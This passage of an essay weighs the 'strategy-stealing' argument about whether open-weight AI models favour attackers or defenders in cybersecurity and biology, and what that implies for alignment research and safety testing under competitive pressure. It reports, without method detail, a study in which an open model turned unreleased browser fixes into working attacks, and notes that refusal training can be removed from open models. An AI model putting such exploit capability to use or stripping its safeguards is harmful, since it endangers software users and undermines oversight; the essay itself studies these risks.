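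Alexander expects the balance to favour defenders but does not say why. In computer security the evidence is mixed. A single software fix helps defenders by protecting everyone who installs it, but it can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An open model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

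Firefox's developers had already found the flaws and written the fixes, so a more capable closed model would not by itself have protected those users. The developers needed to deliver the fixes sooner. In such cases, a six-month lead in AI helps only if people also update their software faster.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. This is an example of strategy-stealing, since attackers and defenders can download the same model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

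In October 2026, developers disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Security teams were under strain, but Lambert reads this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Defenders may therefore suffer serious losses even if they eventually win.

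Biology is harder for defenders, as Amodei's example of a weaponised virus suggests. A six-month lead would help defenders develop tests and vaccines, but it could easily be too short to distribute them. The strategy-stealing argument is weakest here, because having a weapon like the attacker's does not protect people from infection.

### What follows for alignment research

The strategy-stealing argument implies that unsafe models are a reason to expect more from alignment research, contrary to the mootness claim. If only careful companies could build advanced AI, a company that didn't know how to align its next model could wait, and the main loss would be delay. If others are already running unsafe models, waiting also lets those models gain influence, so a method that allowed the careful company to go ahead safely would be worth more.

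The argument also makes the research goal more modest. Researchers would have to let people use AI to gain and keep influence as effectively as an unaligned system could, but they could leave for later the questions of what a good future looks like and how to make AI pursue it. But as Carlsmith points out in his talk, this would protect people's ability to pursue good goals without ensuring that those goals could compete.

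The strategy-stealing argument favours some kinds of safety research over others. Methods that make advanced models obey their operators without slowing the models down become more valuable, as do tools that use those models to find and repair weaknesses. The argument doesn't support refusal training when anyone can remove it from the model. Alignment becomes more valuable as unsafe systems spread, but only up to a point. If a single attack that takes few resources could cause a catastrophe that no defender could prevent, even perfectly aligned systems would offer little protection.

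Companies may also use the argument to justify rushing. The time a leading developer spends making sure its systems are aligned is time it can't spend on growth. If capacity doubles every two months, a developer with a six-month lead has an advantage of 8 to 1, which falls to 2.8 to 1 if it delays its next model for three months of tests. If it skips the tests, it may keep its lead with a system that is not aligned, and then the argument no longer applies. Research that shortened the tests to one month without making them less reliable would preserve an advantage of about 5.7 to 1.
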